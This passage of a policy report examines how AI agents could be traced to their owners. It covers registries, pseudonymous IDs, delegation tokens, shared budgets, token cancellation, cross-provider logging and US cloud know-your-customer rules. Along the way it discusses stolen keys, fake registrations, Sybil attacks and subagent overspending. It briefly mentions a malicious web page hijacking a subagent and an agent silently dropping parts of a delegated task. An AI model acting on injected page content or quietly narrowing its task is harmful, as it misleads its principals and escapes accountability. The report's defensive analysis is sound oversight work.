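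| PPID and profile | An agent with a principal | Third-party registry | Agent presents the PPID | Ask the registry or escrow holder | Owner cancels permissions; registry could stop confirming the PPID | Workshop proposal |
| ANS | One version of an agent at a domain | Registration authority | Agent proves it has the certificate's key | Domain holder, or company code if supplied | Authority records it in the log | In early use; specifications are drafts |
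| Drake's registry | A long-lived agent | Central registry, through registrars | Agent signs each request | Ask the registrar, which may not know | Only an active key holder can retire it | Beta; Internet-Draft |
| DID with delegation | A key holder | The owner creates it | Agent signs with its key | Follow the delegation to a human's identifier | Owner changes keys; issuers cancel credentials | DIDs are a web standard; the combination is a proposal |
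| ERC-8004 | An entry on Ethereum | Anyone, through a public program | Account signs | Match the account to outside records | Token holder changes the entry | In use on Ethereum |

### Tracing a scam message

Suppose an agent messages a guesthouse in Lisbon about a guest's booking, saying that the guest has overpaid and asking for €400 to be returned to a new account. The guesthouse pays and then discovers that the guest never sent the message. The agent belongs to a man called Daniel.

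With PPIDs, the trace could go as follows, assuming that the guesthouse's software asked for a PPID and required a signature:

1. The guesthouse gives the police the message, the signature and the PPID.
2. The police check the signature against the public key registered for that PPID. This shows that somebody with the key signed the message.
3. They ask the registry for the principal. If an escrow holder has the name, they first need legal authority to obtain it.
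4. The holder gives them Daniel's name and the evidence that he supplied when he registered.
5. Daniel may reply that a thief had his key or that somebody had hijacked his agent. The police compare his account with the deployer's logs and the bank records.

The procedure is like tracing a speeding driver through the car's registered keeper. It can easily fail at the first step because checking a PPID is optional. If the guesthouse's software did not request one, there is no PPID to look up in the registry.

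In Drake's registry, the software would have collected better technical evidence, but the route to Daniel is less certain:

1. The software looks up the agent's identifier and finds its current registrar. It checks that this registrar issued the access token and that the key named in the token signed the message.
2. The police use the public lookup, which does not disclose device keys or the operator's contact details.
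3. They ask the registrar, which gives them Daniel's details if it ever collected them.
4. If it did not, they try to trace his device. For a physical security token, the central registry stores a hash of text such as "piv:yubico:26877085", where the number is the device's serial number. The police could obtain the hash with a court order and try all 100 million eight-digit numbers, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.
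5. They ask the manufacturer or shop who bought the device. If Daniel paid cash, they may learn nothing more.

This second trace could show with little doubt which device signed the message but still not identify a suspect. The guesthouse can at least block the identifier, and Daniel would need another device to get a new identity at the same tier.

Chan and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an agent makes scam phone calls. They conclude that IDs might only save time, because police can already ask internet providers who was using a network address. The time saved could matter a good deal when the address leads to a rented server that thousands of people's agents share.

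### Stolen keys

If an attacker uses Ana's identifier for their own agent, the registry will direct investigators to Ana. Chan and colleagues worry that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They recommend that everyone who can see an ID be able to see when it has been compromised, and that an ID not be the only evidence in an investigation. A registry could support this by recording exactly when an owner reported a theft and treating later signatures as suspect.

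ANS records revocations in its public log, and its specification covers monitoring for unauthorised changes. These measures help if the owner is watching. But a thief who takes over the whole domain could pass the automated checks and obtain a new certificate, and the log would then record the fraudulent registration as if it were legitimate.

Drake's design keeps the key in hardware so that a thief cannot copy it. Malware on the owner's computer can still use the chip to sign, and anyone who steals the device can use it. The thief could also enrol a second device and disable the owner's backup. The owner can turn on a hold that blocks such changes until the registrar has made its own checks, perhaps by calling the owner back.

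An owner who loses their only device permanently loses control of the identity. Drake defends this rule because an attacker could otherwise pretend to have lost a device and ask for a replacement. The rule seems too severe for an ownership registry. A car owner who loses the registration document can prove who they are and get another, and an agent's verified owner should be able to regain control of the identity in the same way.

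Blockchain entries are also hard to recover. A thief with the key to an ERC-8004 account can transfer the agent's entry to another account, and no registrar can reverse it. Ramil and colleagues limit the damage from a stolen agent key by giving each delegation an expiry date and restricted permissions.

### False registrations

A criminal could register an agent in a stranger's name, or pay a penniless person to act as its owner. Cryptography can't detect either in any of these schemes, because every signature would be valid. Protection has to come from the identity check and from penalties for lying.

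For PPIDs, the risk lies with the registry that ties the agent to its principal. If several registries compete for customers, the least careful one may attract the most fraud. Hadfield and colleagues would let services ask for more information before risky transactions, so a bank, for example, would have a second chance to notice a false name. Services would also need to know which registries check identities properly.

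With ANS, a fraudster can buy a domain that looks like a hotel chain's and truthfully register an agent under it. The hotel chain could search the public log for similar names, but a traveller who misread the address would see a valid certificate.

Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent hardware evidence and label ordinary software keys as physical devices. The central registry catches duplicates but cannot recognise an invented fingerprint. A dishonest registrar could also reserve someone's real device for a key the owner does not control, and the owner could then never enrol it. Drake relies on accreditation, audits, and services choosing which registrars to trust. The authorities can revoke a dishonest registrar's right to vouch for agents but cannot delete the false identities it created.

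Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme because an attacker who compromised its trusted issuer could get a swapped model approved. Their own method checks an agent's behaviour without relying on the issuer, so it could detect the swap. It would not detect a false owner, because a model behaves the same way whoever it is registered to.

### Mass creation of fake identities

A website may allow each agent one free trial or one review. An attacker who can create 1,000 identities gets 1,000 trials or reviews. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

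DIDs alone offer almost no protection. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so they add delegation from a human. Creating an ERC-8004 entry costs a transaction fee, but raising the fee would also burden honest owners.

Under ANS, the holder of a domain can cheaply create as many names as they like by adding subdomains. A website can block the whole domain, which forces an attacker to buy more domains. At perhaps €10 each, 1,000 domains would cost about €10,000.

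Hardware raises the price further. If a security token costs €50, 1,000 identities at Drake's second tier cost €50,000, and a blocked token cannot get a new identity. But most commercial agents run in data centres. A server's TPM normally supports one top-tier identity, even if the server runs agents for hundreds of customers, and the virtual TPMs that cloud companies provide do not qualify. A website that required physical devices would therefore turn away many legitimate agents, but accepting software keys would give up the protection.

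An identity check limits attackers by making their agents traceable to them. Daniel can register 1,000 agents under his own name, but one investigation leads to him. However, pseudonyms may hide the connection from the website he is abusing. If each agent gets its own PPID, his agents look like 1,000 unrelated visitors. If the registry calculates the PPID from the owner and the website, all of Daniel's agents have the same PPID on that website, which can block them together. The second method is better for most purposes. Separate instance numbers can still distinguish the agents, so the website can block one faulty agent without blocking an honest owner's others.

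### Exposure of a user's activity

A permanent identifier lets strangers compile a history of an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites, and note that a long-running assistant's record could reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the assistant. Even without a name, the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify the person behind it.

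PPIDs solve this best, provided that the value is different at each website. But if the profile Ana's agent shows to both the hotel and the airline includes her name, or an unusual description of her trip, they can match their records anyway. The registry's operator may also learn too much. If every website contacts the registry to confirm a PPID, the operator can see where Ana's agent has been. A signed certificate that websites can check themselves would avoid most of those enquiries, although they would still need a recent list of cancelled certificates.

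Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier makes an agent easy to track. The draft keeps operators' details out of the central registry and lets agents opt out of all but a minimal public record. An agent can also prove its hardware tier without revealing its identifier, which would be enough for a website that only wants to limit free trials.

A public log also reduces privacy. Anybody can read the ANS log, and it keeps the names of agents for years after they shut down. This may be acceptable for a travel company's booking agent, but a log of the agents that individuals run could reveal, for example, that somebody had used one for medical advice. Ethereum transactions are also public and permanent, so a single leak connecting a name to an account exposes the account's whole history.

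#### Putting the owner's name in escrow

Hadfield and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data, including the link between a PPID and its principal, with a neutral third party. The third party would disclose some or all of the data only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. This protects Ana from a hotel that tries to identify her, but it makes the third party an attractive target for thieves and for governments that want to know who runs which agents.

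The registry could reduce that risk by encrypting the names with a key *k* and splitting the key between two organisations. It would generate a random number *a* of the same length as *k* and calculate *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It would then give *a* to one organisation and *b* to the other, and delete *k*. Neither organisation can learn anything about the key from its own share, but together they can recover it, since *a* ⊕ *b* = *k*. Two organisations in different countries would be harder to hack or coerce than one.

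The more common problem may be that escrow makes small claims too expensive. A British driver with a dented car can ask for the keeper's details for £2.50. If the guesthouse needs a court order to find out who took its €400, it will probably give up. The registry could handle requests to contact an owner separately from requests for the owner's name. On a credible complaint, it would forward the message without revealing the name, and suspend the agent if nobody replied. It would disclose the name under a stricter procedure, with an inexpensive option for small claims. It would also record every disclosure, and the owner could later inspect the record.

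### Combining the identifiers

A registry can combine these schemes. For an agent like Ana's, the travel company, as owner of record, could use an ANS certificate once the registry had verified the company's legal identity. Each message would carry the company's signature, an instance number and a pseudonym for Ana that was different for each website. The company would keep the record linking these pseudonyms to Ana's account.

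Someone who runs an agent at home would verify their identity once, with a registry or through a state ID, and receive pseudonyms directly. If they had a security chip, they could keep their signing key in it to protect the key from copying. Because the identity check would establish the owner, someone who lost the chip could go to the registry for a new key.

An ownership registry would have to drop Drake's ban on administrative cancellation. It needs the power to suspend an agent whose owner has disappeared or whose key a criminal is using, with a quick appeal for owners who think the registry has made a mistake. Websites would have to check for suspensions often, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the hours before a daily list arrives.

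## Covering copies, subagents and work across several providers

Ana's agent may leave the hotel booking to a subagent that has no registry entry. The hotel needs a way to connect the subagent to the travel company, and the company needs a way to limit what the subagent can do. A delegation token, a signed digital permission, can do both.

### Passing on limited authority

Arbel and colleagues describe how this could work for the agent that made 17 copies of itself. The agent holds its owner's master key and signs a different token for each copy. Copy 1 may inspect network settings but not change them. Copy 5 may look into outside services but needs permission to spend money on them, and copy 12 may make purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop checks the signature and the limits before it accepts a request. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token to the master key and then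 to the human owner.

Most of the detailed designs build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. Normally a central server issues each OAuth token. An extension called token exchange lets an agent swap its token for a new one that lists everybody who has acted so far. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that this list only records the handovers and does not make each subagent's authority narrower than its parent's. The agent also has to contact the server at every handover.

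Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, would let the agent write the narrower token itself. They include Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, and Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*. In Asor's version, a token contains the holder's public key, the permitted actions, any limits, an expiry time and a hash of the parent token. A child token has to satisfy these rules:

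actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)

limit(child) ≤ limit(parent)

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

A child that simply leaves out one of its parent's limits also fails, because having no limit would be broader.

Suppose the travel company gives Ana's agent a token to book flights and hotels for up to €600 until 18:00. The agent gives its subagent a token to book hotels for up to €300 until 17:15. When the subagent tries to book a €240 room, the hotel's software makes the following checks:

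1. Both tokens have valid signatures, and the first leads to a key that the hotel already trusts.
2. The hash in the second token matches the first token, so nobody has attached it to a different, broader parent.
3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. The second token is no broader than the first.
5. Neither token has expired or appears on the list of cancelled tokens.
6. The subagent can sign this request with the key named in its token.
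7. The booking is within the second token's limits.

The hotel can do all this without contacting the travel company if it has a recent list of cancelled tokens. But the chain ends at a key, and the hotel still has to know whose key it is. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, notes that software can fetch an unfamiliar company's key automatically, but somebody must first establish that the key belongs to that company. A registry could do this once on behalf of all hotels.

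*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) tested a working version of such a chain against 600 attacks of six kinds, including forged tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the token's scope. The chain rejected all 600, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 400. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the attacks did not include a stolen key or several subagents overspending together. A token also cannot stop misuse of the authority it grants. If a malicious web page tricks Ana's subagent into booking the wrong hotel for €240, the booking will pass every check.

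Most of these designs are still drafts by individuals. An IETF working group has adopted a related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with its own version. Reece found in August 2026 that no widely deployed system both let a business check a whole chain from another organisation without calling back and supported cancellation and a joint audit.

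### Seventeen subagents with one budget

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $1,000 and gives each of its 17 subagents a token for $100. Every token passes the check because $100 is less than $1,000, but together the subagents can spend $1,700.

The token formats do not prevent this. Asor relies on the issuer's own systems to limit how many subagents a parent can have. In Prakash's protocol, each token states a maximum budget, but the software that checks it does not add up earlier payments. A single subagent could therefore overspend too. If it made a $100 purchase at each of three shops, and each shop looked only at its own sale, all three would accept.

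The agent could divide the money in advance and give each subagent $58.82. That keeps the total under $1,000, but a subagent that needs $90 cannot use what another has left over.

A shared counter is more flexible. Before each payment, the payment service reserves the amount on the counter. After ten payments of $100 the balance is zero, and the counter rejects the next request, whichever subagent makes it. The counter has to process requests one at a time, or two subagents could both reserve the last $100.

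The counter also has to be reachable. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that if a connection breaks, keeping the same undivided money available on both sides risks overspending. A subagent that must keep working offline needs its own share set aside beforehand.

A less obvious problem is that a lost message can lead subagents to overspend a shared budget. Zhu and Wang give an example, restated here in dollars. Two subagents share a budget of $200, with $100 each. The first sends a $100 payment, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the $100 to the budget. The second subagent, which has already spent its own $100, spends the returned money as well. Then the original payment goes through, bringing total spending to $300.

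Their solution is to keep the money reserved until the payment service sends an authenticated receipt or proof that no payment happened. At every moment, the amounts must satisfy

available + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

The $1,000 budget might be split into $500 available, $100 reserved, $100 uncertain and $300 spent. Zhu and Wang tested the method with simulated crashes, repeated messages and late payments, and spending stayed within the budget. The method depends on every payment going through a gateway that enforces the rules, so an agent with a saved card number could get around it. An unresolved payment may also tie up money indefinitely.

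### Cancelling the parent's token

Suppose the parent's token is valid from 12:00 to 12:15. At 12:01 the travel company discovers that somebody has hijacked the agent, and cancels the token. A hotel that checks tokens offline, without an updated list, will go on accepting it for another 14 minutes. In the worst case the company cancels the token just after issuing it, and the exposure lasts almost the full 15 minutes:

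exposure ≤ expiry of the cancelled token − time of cancellation

The 15-minute lifetime has to apply to the parent's own token. If that token lasts 24 hours and only the subagents' tokens last 15 minutes, the hijacked parent can keep signing new subagent tokens until its own token expires.

A hotel that downloads the list of cancelled tokens every five minutes could accept a cancelled token for about five minutes. Reece proposes that the hotel refuse requests when its list is older than a set limit, so that an attacker gains nothing by blocking the download. Cancelling the parent's token stops all 17 subagents without anybody having to find them, because their chains all include that token. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires the software to check every link for cancellation and does not let it rely on an earlier result. The company should cancel only the hijacked agent's token, since cancelling the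 company's registered key would also stop every other customer's agent.

Designers disagree about how much support for cancelling tokens is worth building. Niyikiza leaves cancellation out of the draft and recommends short token lifetimes. Prakash also prefers short-lived tokens, lasting under an hour, with an optional cancellation list. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), another individual draft, instead describes cancellation that spreads through the delegation chain in real time. According to Asor, a server in that design can immediately refuse a cancelled token and any tokens derived from it, but the server has to be online.

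The company can also set the shared counter's balance to zero, so the subagents can no longer pay even where a hotel would still accept their tokens. They could still send messages or read files during the remaining minutes. Payments that have already gone through would need to be refunded.

It therefore makes sense to allow offline checks for searches and price comparisons but require an online check for payments, contracts and deleting data. Niyikiza already requires a record of used requests for any action that cannot be undone, so that nobody can reuse a request. This means the software has to keep some up-to-date records for these actions anyway.

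### Telling copies apart

#### A subagent with its own token

In Prakash's protocol, the parent creates a new pair of keys for each short-lived subagent, and the public key serves as the subagent's identifier. The subagent doesn't need a registry entry. A hotel can tell this subagent's requests from those of its siblings, see which agent authorised it, and follow the chain to the registered owner. The company can cancel the subagent's token separately.

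The hotel cannot tell which model the subagent uses, or whether two keys belong to the same program. Since the parent generated the private key, it could keep a copy and sign as the subagent. It would be safer for the subagent to generate its own key pair and send the parent only the public key.

#### An exact copy with the same key

If somebody copies the whole agent, including its private key, neither the registry nor the hotel can tell which copy sent a message, and cancelling the key stops both copies. Niyikiza's requirement that the agent sign each request does not help, because both copies can sign.

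Requiring each request made with a key to carry the next number in a sequence could reveal a copy, because two copies working separately would soon send the same number. The duplicate would show that two programs are using the key, but not which one the owner authorised.

The registry should require a separate key for each copy. Several copies on the same machine could still share a key, even if it is stored in a security chip. An owner who lets copies share a key should be presumed responsible for everything it signs until they report it stolen.

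#### An altered copy that someone else runs

Suppose Daniel downloads an agent that its developer has published, removes its safeguards and runs it himself. If he registers it under his own name, the entry identifies him. If he doesn't register it, a website that requires registration can refuse it, but nobody can use the registry to find out who is running it. If he has also stolen the original agent's key, the website will mistake his copy for the original owner's agent.

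The model hash that Ramil and colleagues propose can show that two models differ but not whether one descends from the other, because changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash. A hotel also cannot inspect a model on Daniel's computer. Special hardware could verify what is running there, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so more people can use their framework. Their behaviour check could still flag an altered model. But an ordinary software update can also change an agent's behaviour, so a mismatch would justify an investigation, not an automatic accusation.

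### One task across several companies

Suppose the travel company's main agent uses a model from Provider A. The agent passes the hotel booking to a specialist firm, whose subagent uses a model from Provider B and runs on a separate host's computers. The trail can break at several points:

1. Ana sends her request. The travel company logs her account and the instance number, and signs a token for the main agent.
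2. The main agent's software sends the request to Provider A, which sees the travel company's account but not Ana's. The model's reply typically carries no signature that an outsider could check later.
3. The main agent describes the job to the specialist firm's subagent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may shorten a task or leave parts of it out at this stage. Ana's request for a refundable room could disappear. If the software sends only the description and not the token, the chain of signatures ends here.
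4. The subagent contacts Provider B, which sees only the specialist firm's account. The two model providers have no number in common for the job.
5. The subagent books the room. If it uses the specialist firm's general login, the hotel sees that firm but neither Ana nor the travel company.
6. The subagent finishes, and the host's machine deletes its private key and any logs that nobody has copied elsewhere.

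Reece observes that no single organisation sees the whole chain in such a case, so the records have to fit together afterwards, and later changes to any company's record should be detectable. The simplest way to connect the records is for every party to log the same random task number. The table shows what each party would need to keep.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
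| Travel company | Ana's account and the main agent's work | The link between Ana and the task number; every token it issued |
| Provider A | The travel company's account, prompts and replies | Task number, time, model version, and hashes of the prompt and reply |
| Specialist firm | The job description and the subagent's work | The token it received, the subagent's public key, and the task's instructions and result |
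| Provider B | The specialist firm's account, prompts and replies | The same details as Provider A |
| Host | Who rented the machine, its network address and running times | Those details, with the task number if the firm supplied one |
| Hotel | The booking request | The full chain of tokens, the signed request and the time of the check |

The hotel must keep the tokens themselves, because a note that the check succeeded can't prove later who authorised the booking. The model providers can protect Ana's privacy by keeping hashes instead of full conversations, but a hash is useful only if another party still has the original text to compare with it.

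*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes tokens that name both the acting agent and the principal, which would help at the third step. Prakash notes that such tokens suit services within one organisation but do not solve the handover to another company. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would put a verifiable record of the handovers in the token.

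Prakash would also let the subagent sign a completion record containing the cost and a hash of the result. By default the subagent is reporting on its own work, so the record shows who made the statement but not that it is true. The main agent or an outside auditor can add a signature after checking the result.

All this fails if a service never asks for a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that connect agents to tools, none of which checked who was calling. The agent can also bypass the token if Ana has saved her hotel password in its browser, because it can then log in as her. Reece warns that in that case a valid token shows what the agent presented but not which authority it used. The specialist firm should therefore run its subagents without saved passwords or general logins.

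### When a copy needs its own entry

Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for agents lasting anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, and that record how agents split, copy themselves and merge. A central registry cannot usefully create an entry for a 20-millisecond agent, but a token can cover it.

A copy should need its own registry entry when someone else takes responsibility for it, or when it will keep spending money or signing contracts after its parent's authority ends. A subagent that works for a few minutes under its parent's token should need only a line in the deployer's log. This would require fewer entries than the proposal by Blycha and colleagues to register every copy.

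Each record of ancestry could contain the new agent's identifier and public key, its parents' identifiers, the date, the type of change and a hash of the model. The parent's owner should sign the record, because otherwise anyone could falsely claim that their agent descended from a respected one. For a short-lived subagent, the delegation token already includes this signature, so the deployer can keep the token after it expires. The main gap is that someone who secretly alters a published model will not request a signature.

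A merged agent needs a list of its parents, but it should not automatically receive their combined budgets. Zhu and Wang point out that two branches may both refer to the same money, in which case adding their limits would create spending power the owner never granted. If two subagents each hold a token for $100, the merged agent should have $200 only if the owner had set aside a separate $100 for each.

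### The cost in delay and storage

The checks are fast. In Prakash's tests, each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with a Google model, creating, passing on and checking the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds. Almost all the rest was the model's response time.

An online check is slower because a message has to travel to a server and back, which could take tens of milliseconds or more. That delay would hardly matter for a hotel booking, given the model's own response time, but it would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. The server could also fail or become overloaded. As with pseudonyms, online checks also show the issuer where the agent has been.

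Storage should be affordable. If a million customers each start 17 subagents a day and the deployer keeps a two-token chain for each subagent, Prakash's format needs about 940 bytes per chain, or 16 gigabytes a day and 5.8 terabytes a year. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 kilobytes per token, which would bring the yearly total to between 12 and 50 terabytes. Tokens of that size can exceed many web servers' limits on request headers, so Niyikiza recommends sending them in the body. Full prompts and replies would take far more space and would be the most sensitive records to hold.

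## Checking identity when an agent rents computing power

A delegation token helps only if the agent presents one, and Daniel's scam agent has no reason to. But the agent needs a computer to run on, and unless Daniel owns it, he is renting it from a host that charges him, knows when the machine was running, and can switch it off. Even if the guesthouse's software recorded only a network address and a time, the host could match them to a customer's account. Hosts are a natural place to check identity because the check works even when the agent doesn't cooperate.

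An agent often has two hosts. The software that keeps its memory and sends its messages can run on an ordinary server that costs a few euros a month. That software may connect over the internet to a model running on AI chips in another company's data centre. The main US rule now in force covers only large quantities of AI chips, so it wouldn't cover the ordinary server that probably sent the message to the guesthouse.

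### The US rules and bills

The most detailed plan is the US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). It would apply to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. Free trials would count. So would services that relay internet traffic, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

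When someone applied for an account, the provider would do the following:

1. Find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If they are all US persons, the remaining steps do not apply.
2. Collect each foreign person's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number, and the internet addresses from which they use the account.
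3. Verify their identity before opening the account, using documents or another method.
4. If the check fails, follow a written procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Providers would also certify their procedures to the department every year and report when a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model that can help with cyberattacks. The department could bar particular foreign customers, or whole countries, from US clouds.

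The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill that would order the department to write similar rules, which he would have had little reason to do if such rules were already in force.

Gottheimer's bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The companies would pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if an entity using their service was associated with a "specified foreign entity" (a term from the tax code). The department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. It would also study whether providers could screen out malicious foreign customers in advance.

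The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, clear authority over remote access to controlled technology, but it would not directly require anyone to check a customer's identity. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country.

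The Senate's version is narrower. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, it covers companies that rent out bare computing power but not those that offer a managed service for training models. IAPS recommends adding managed services. The House version appears to also cover finished software used over the internet, which could include AI models and agents. The Senate had not passed either version by early December 2026, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still listed the act as pending legislation in *No Red Flags*.

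The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, controls the chips themselves. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. Under US export law, a supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that this will happen or deliberately avoids the facts.

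If a data centre starts renting to such companies on a large scale after delivery, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

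An earlier Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips that go to China itself. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

| Measure | Whom to identify | What triggers the duty | What to check | What the government receives | Status in early December 2026 |
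|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers and beneficial owners | Opening an account of any size | Identity, address, payment and contact details | Yearly certificates; reports of some AI training | Proposal |
| Gottheimer's bill | Foreign customers | Use of a US cloud service | Identity, with details left to the department | Verifications linked to specified foreign entities | Draft bill |
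| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly | Later BIS rules | Left to BIS | Left to BIS | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| November 2026 rule | Companies tied to listed countries | More than 12,000,000 units of computing power | Headquarters, ownership and control | Licence applications | In force |

All four concern foreign access to American computing power. None requires a host to ask whether a customer is running an agent or to record who is responsible for it.

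### How many agents fit under the threshold

The November rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit comes from an earlier set of chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For one chip,

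TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because each step is two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and the chip's rating is the highest result across the bit lengths it supports.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules do not count this.) The H100's rating is therefore

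2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

and the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $13 million a year. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, so roughly 333 would be enough.

One agent needs far less. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 30 gigabytes and fits in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100s.

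| What a customer rents | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary server that contacts a model elsewhere | No AI chips | 0% |
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.06% |
| 94 such servers | 11,905,664 | 99.2% |

A server can also run many agents, since each one spends much of its time waiting for websites and other programs. If one server could support 50 agents, a customer could run 4,700 without reaching the threshold. BIS set the threshold with the training and running of advanced models in mind, and it may be reasonable for that purpose, but it is far too high to help anyone find the owner of a particular agent.

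A host cannot avoid the rule simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The law firms' summaries are less clear on whether a host must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the host must add it up, it will need to know where even its small business customers have their headquarters.

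### Checks that hosts already make

Large cloud providers usually ask a new customer for a payment card and a phone number. These checks discourage people from opening thousands of free accounts, but they show only that the applicant could use the card and answer the phone. Business customers on large contracts go through more checks, partly because the provider wants to be sure they can pay.

Some model providers ask for more proof of identity. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. This identifies someone at the company that builds an agent, but not the people who use it.

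Governments may also restrict access to a model directly. IAPS describes a letter in which the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS says it is unclear, however, whether existing law covers people who use a model remotely without receiving its weights. To comply with a lasting restriction like this, a model provider would need to know its users' nationalities, which a payment card does not prove.

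Chip sellers have begun to screen clouds as well. Ten days before the November rule took effect, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers went further after the rule, telling smaller AI clouds they would get no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule itself allows rentals below the threshold without a licence.

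Outside the US, China comes closest to a general identity check. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities for internet access, domain registration and several other services, and Chinese cloud providers ask for real-name verification before they sell a server on the mainland. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to verify ordinary customers.

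Since August 2026, EU law has let authorities in one member state order a hosting provider in another to hand over a subscriber's details, normally within ten days and within eight hours in emergencies. Authorities will still get a false name if the subscriber signed up with one.

### What the rules miss

#### Domestic customers

Under the Commerce Department's proposal, a provider's duties would end once it had established that a customer and its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that includes anyone located in the United States. The provider would therefore have to keep identity records for a scammer living in Osaka but not for one living in Ohio, though the guesthouse in Lisbon loses the same €400 in either case.

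The November rule leaves a different gap inside the US, because it applies only to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

#### Small rentals

The case for checking identity even for small accounts is that a threshold based on computing power would exempt most agents. The size of a rental is a poor guide to the harm an agent can do. Daniel's agent needs almost no computing power to send a convincing message, while a laboratory simulating proteins may rent hundreds of chips without ever contacting a stranger. The Commerce Department's proposal avoids this problem by having no minimum size.

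#### Resellers

Many companies rent machines from a large cloud and then rent them out to their own customers. Suppose Daniel gets his server from a small reseller. The large cloud has verified the reseller, so an investigator who asks the cloud for a name gets the reseller's. If the reseller accepts any name and takes hard-to-trace payment, the investigator may be unable to connect the server to Daniel.

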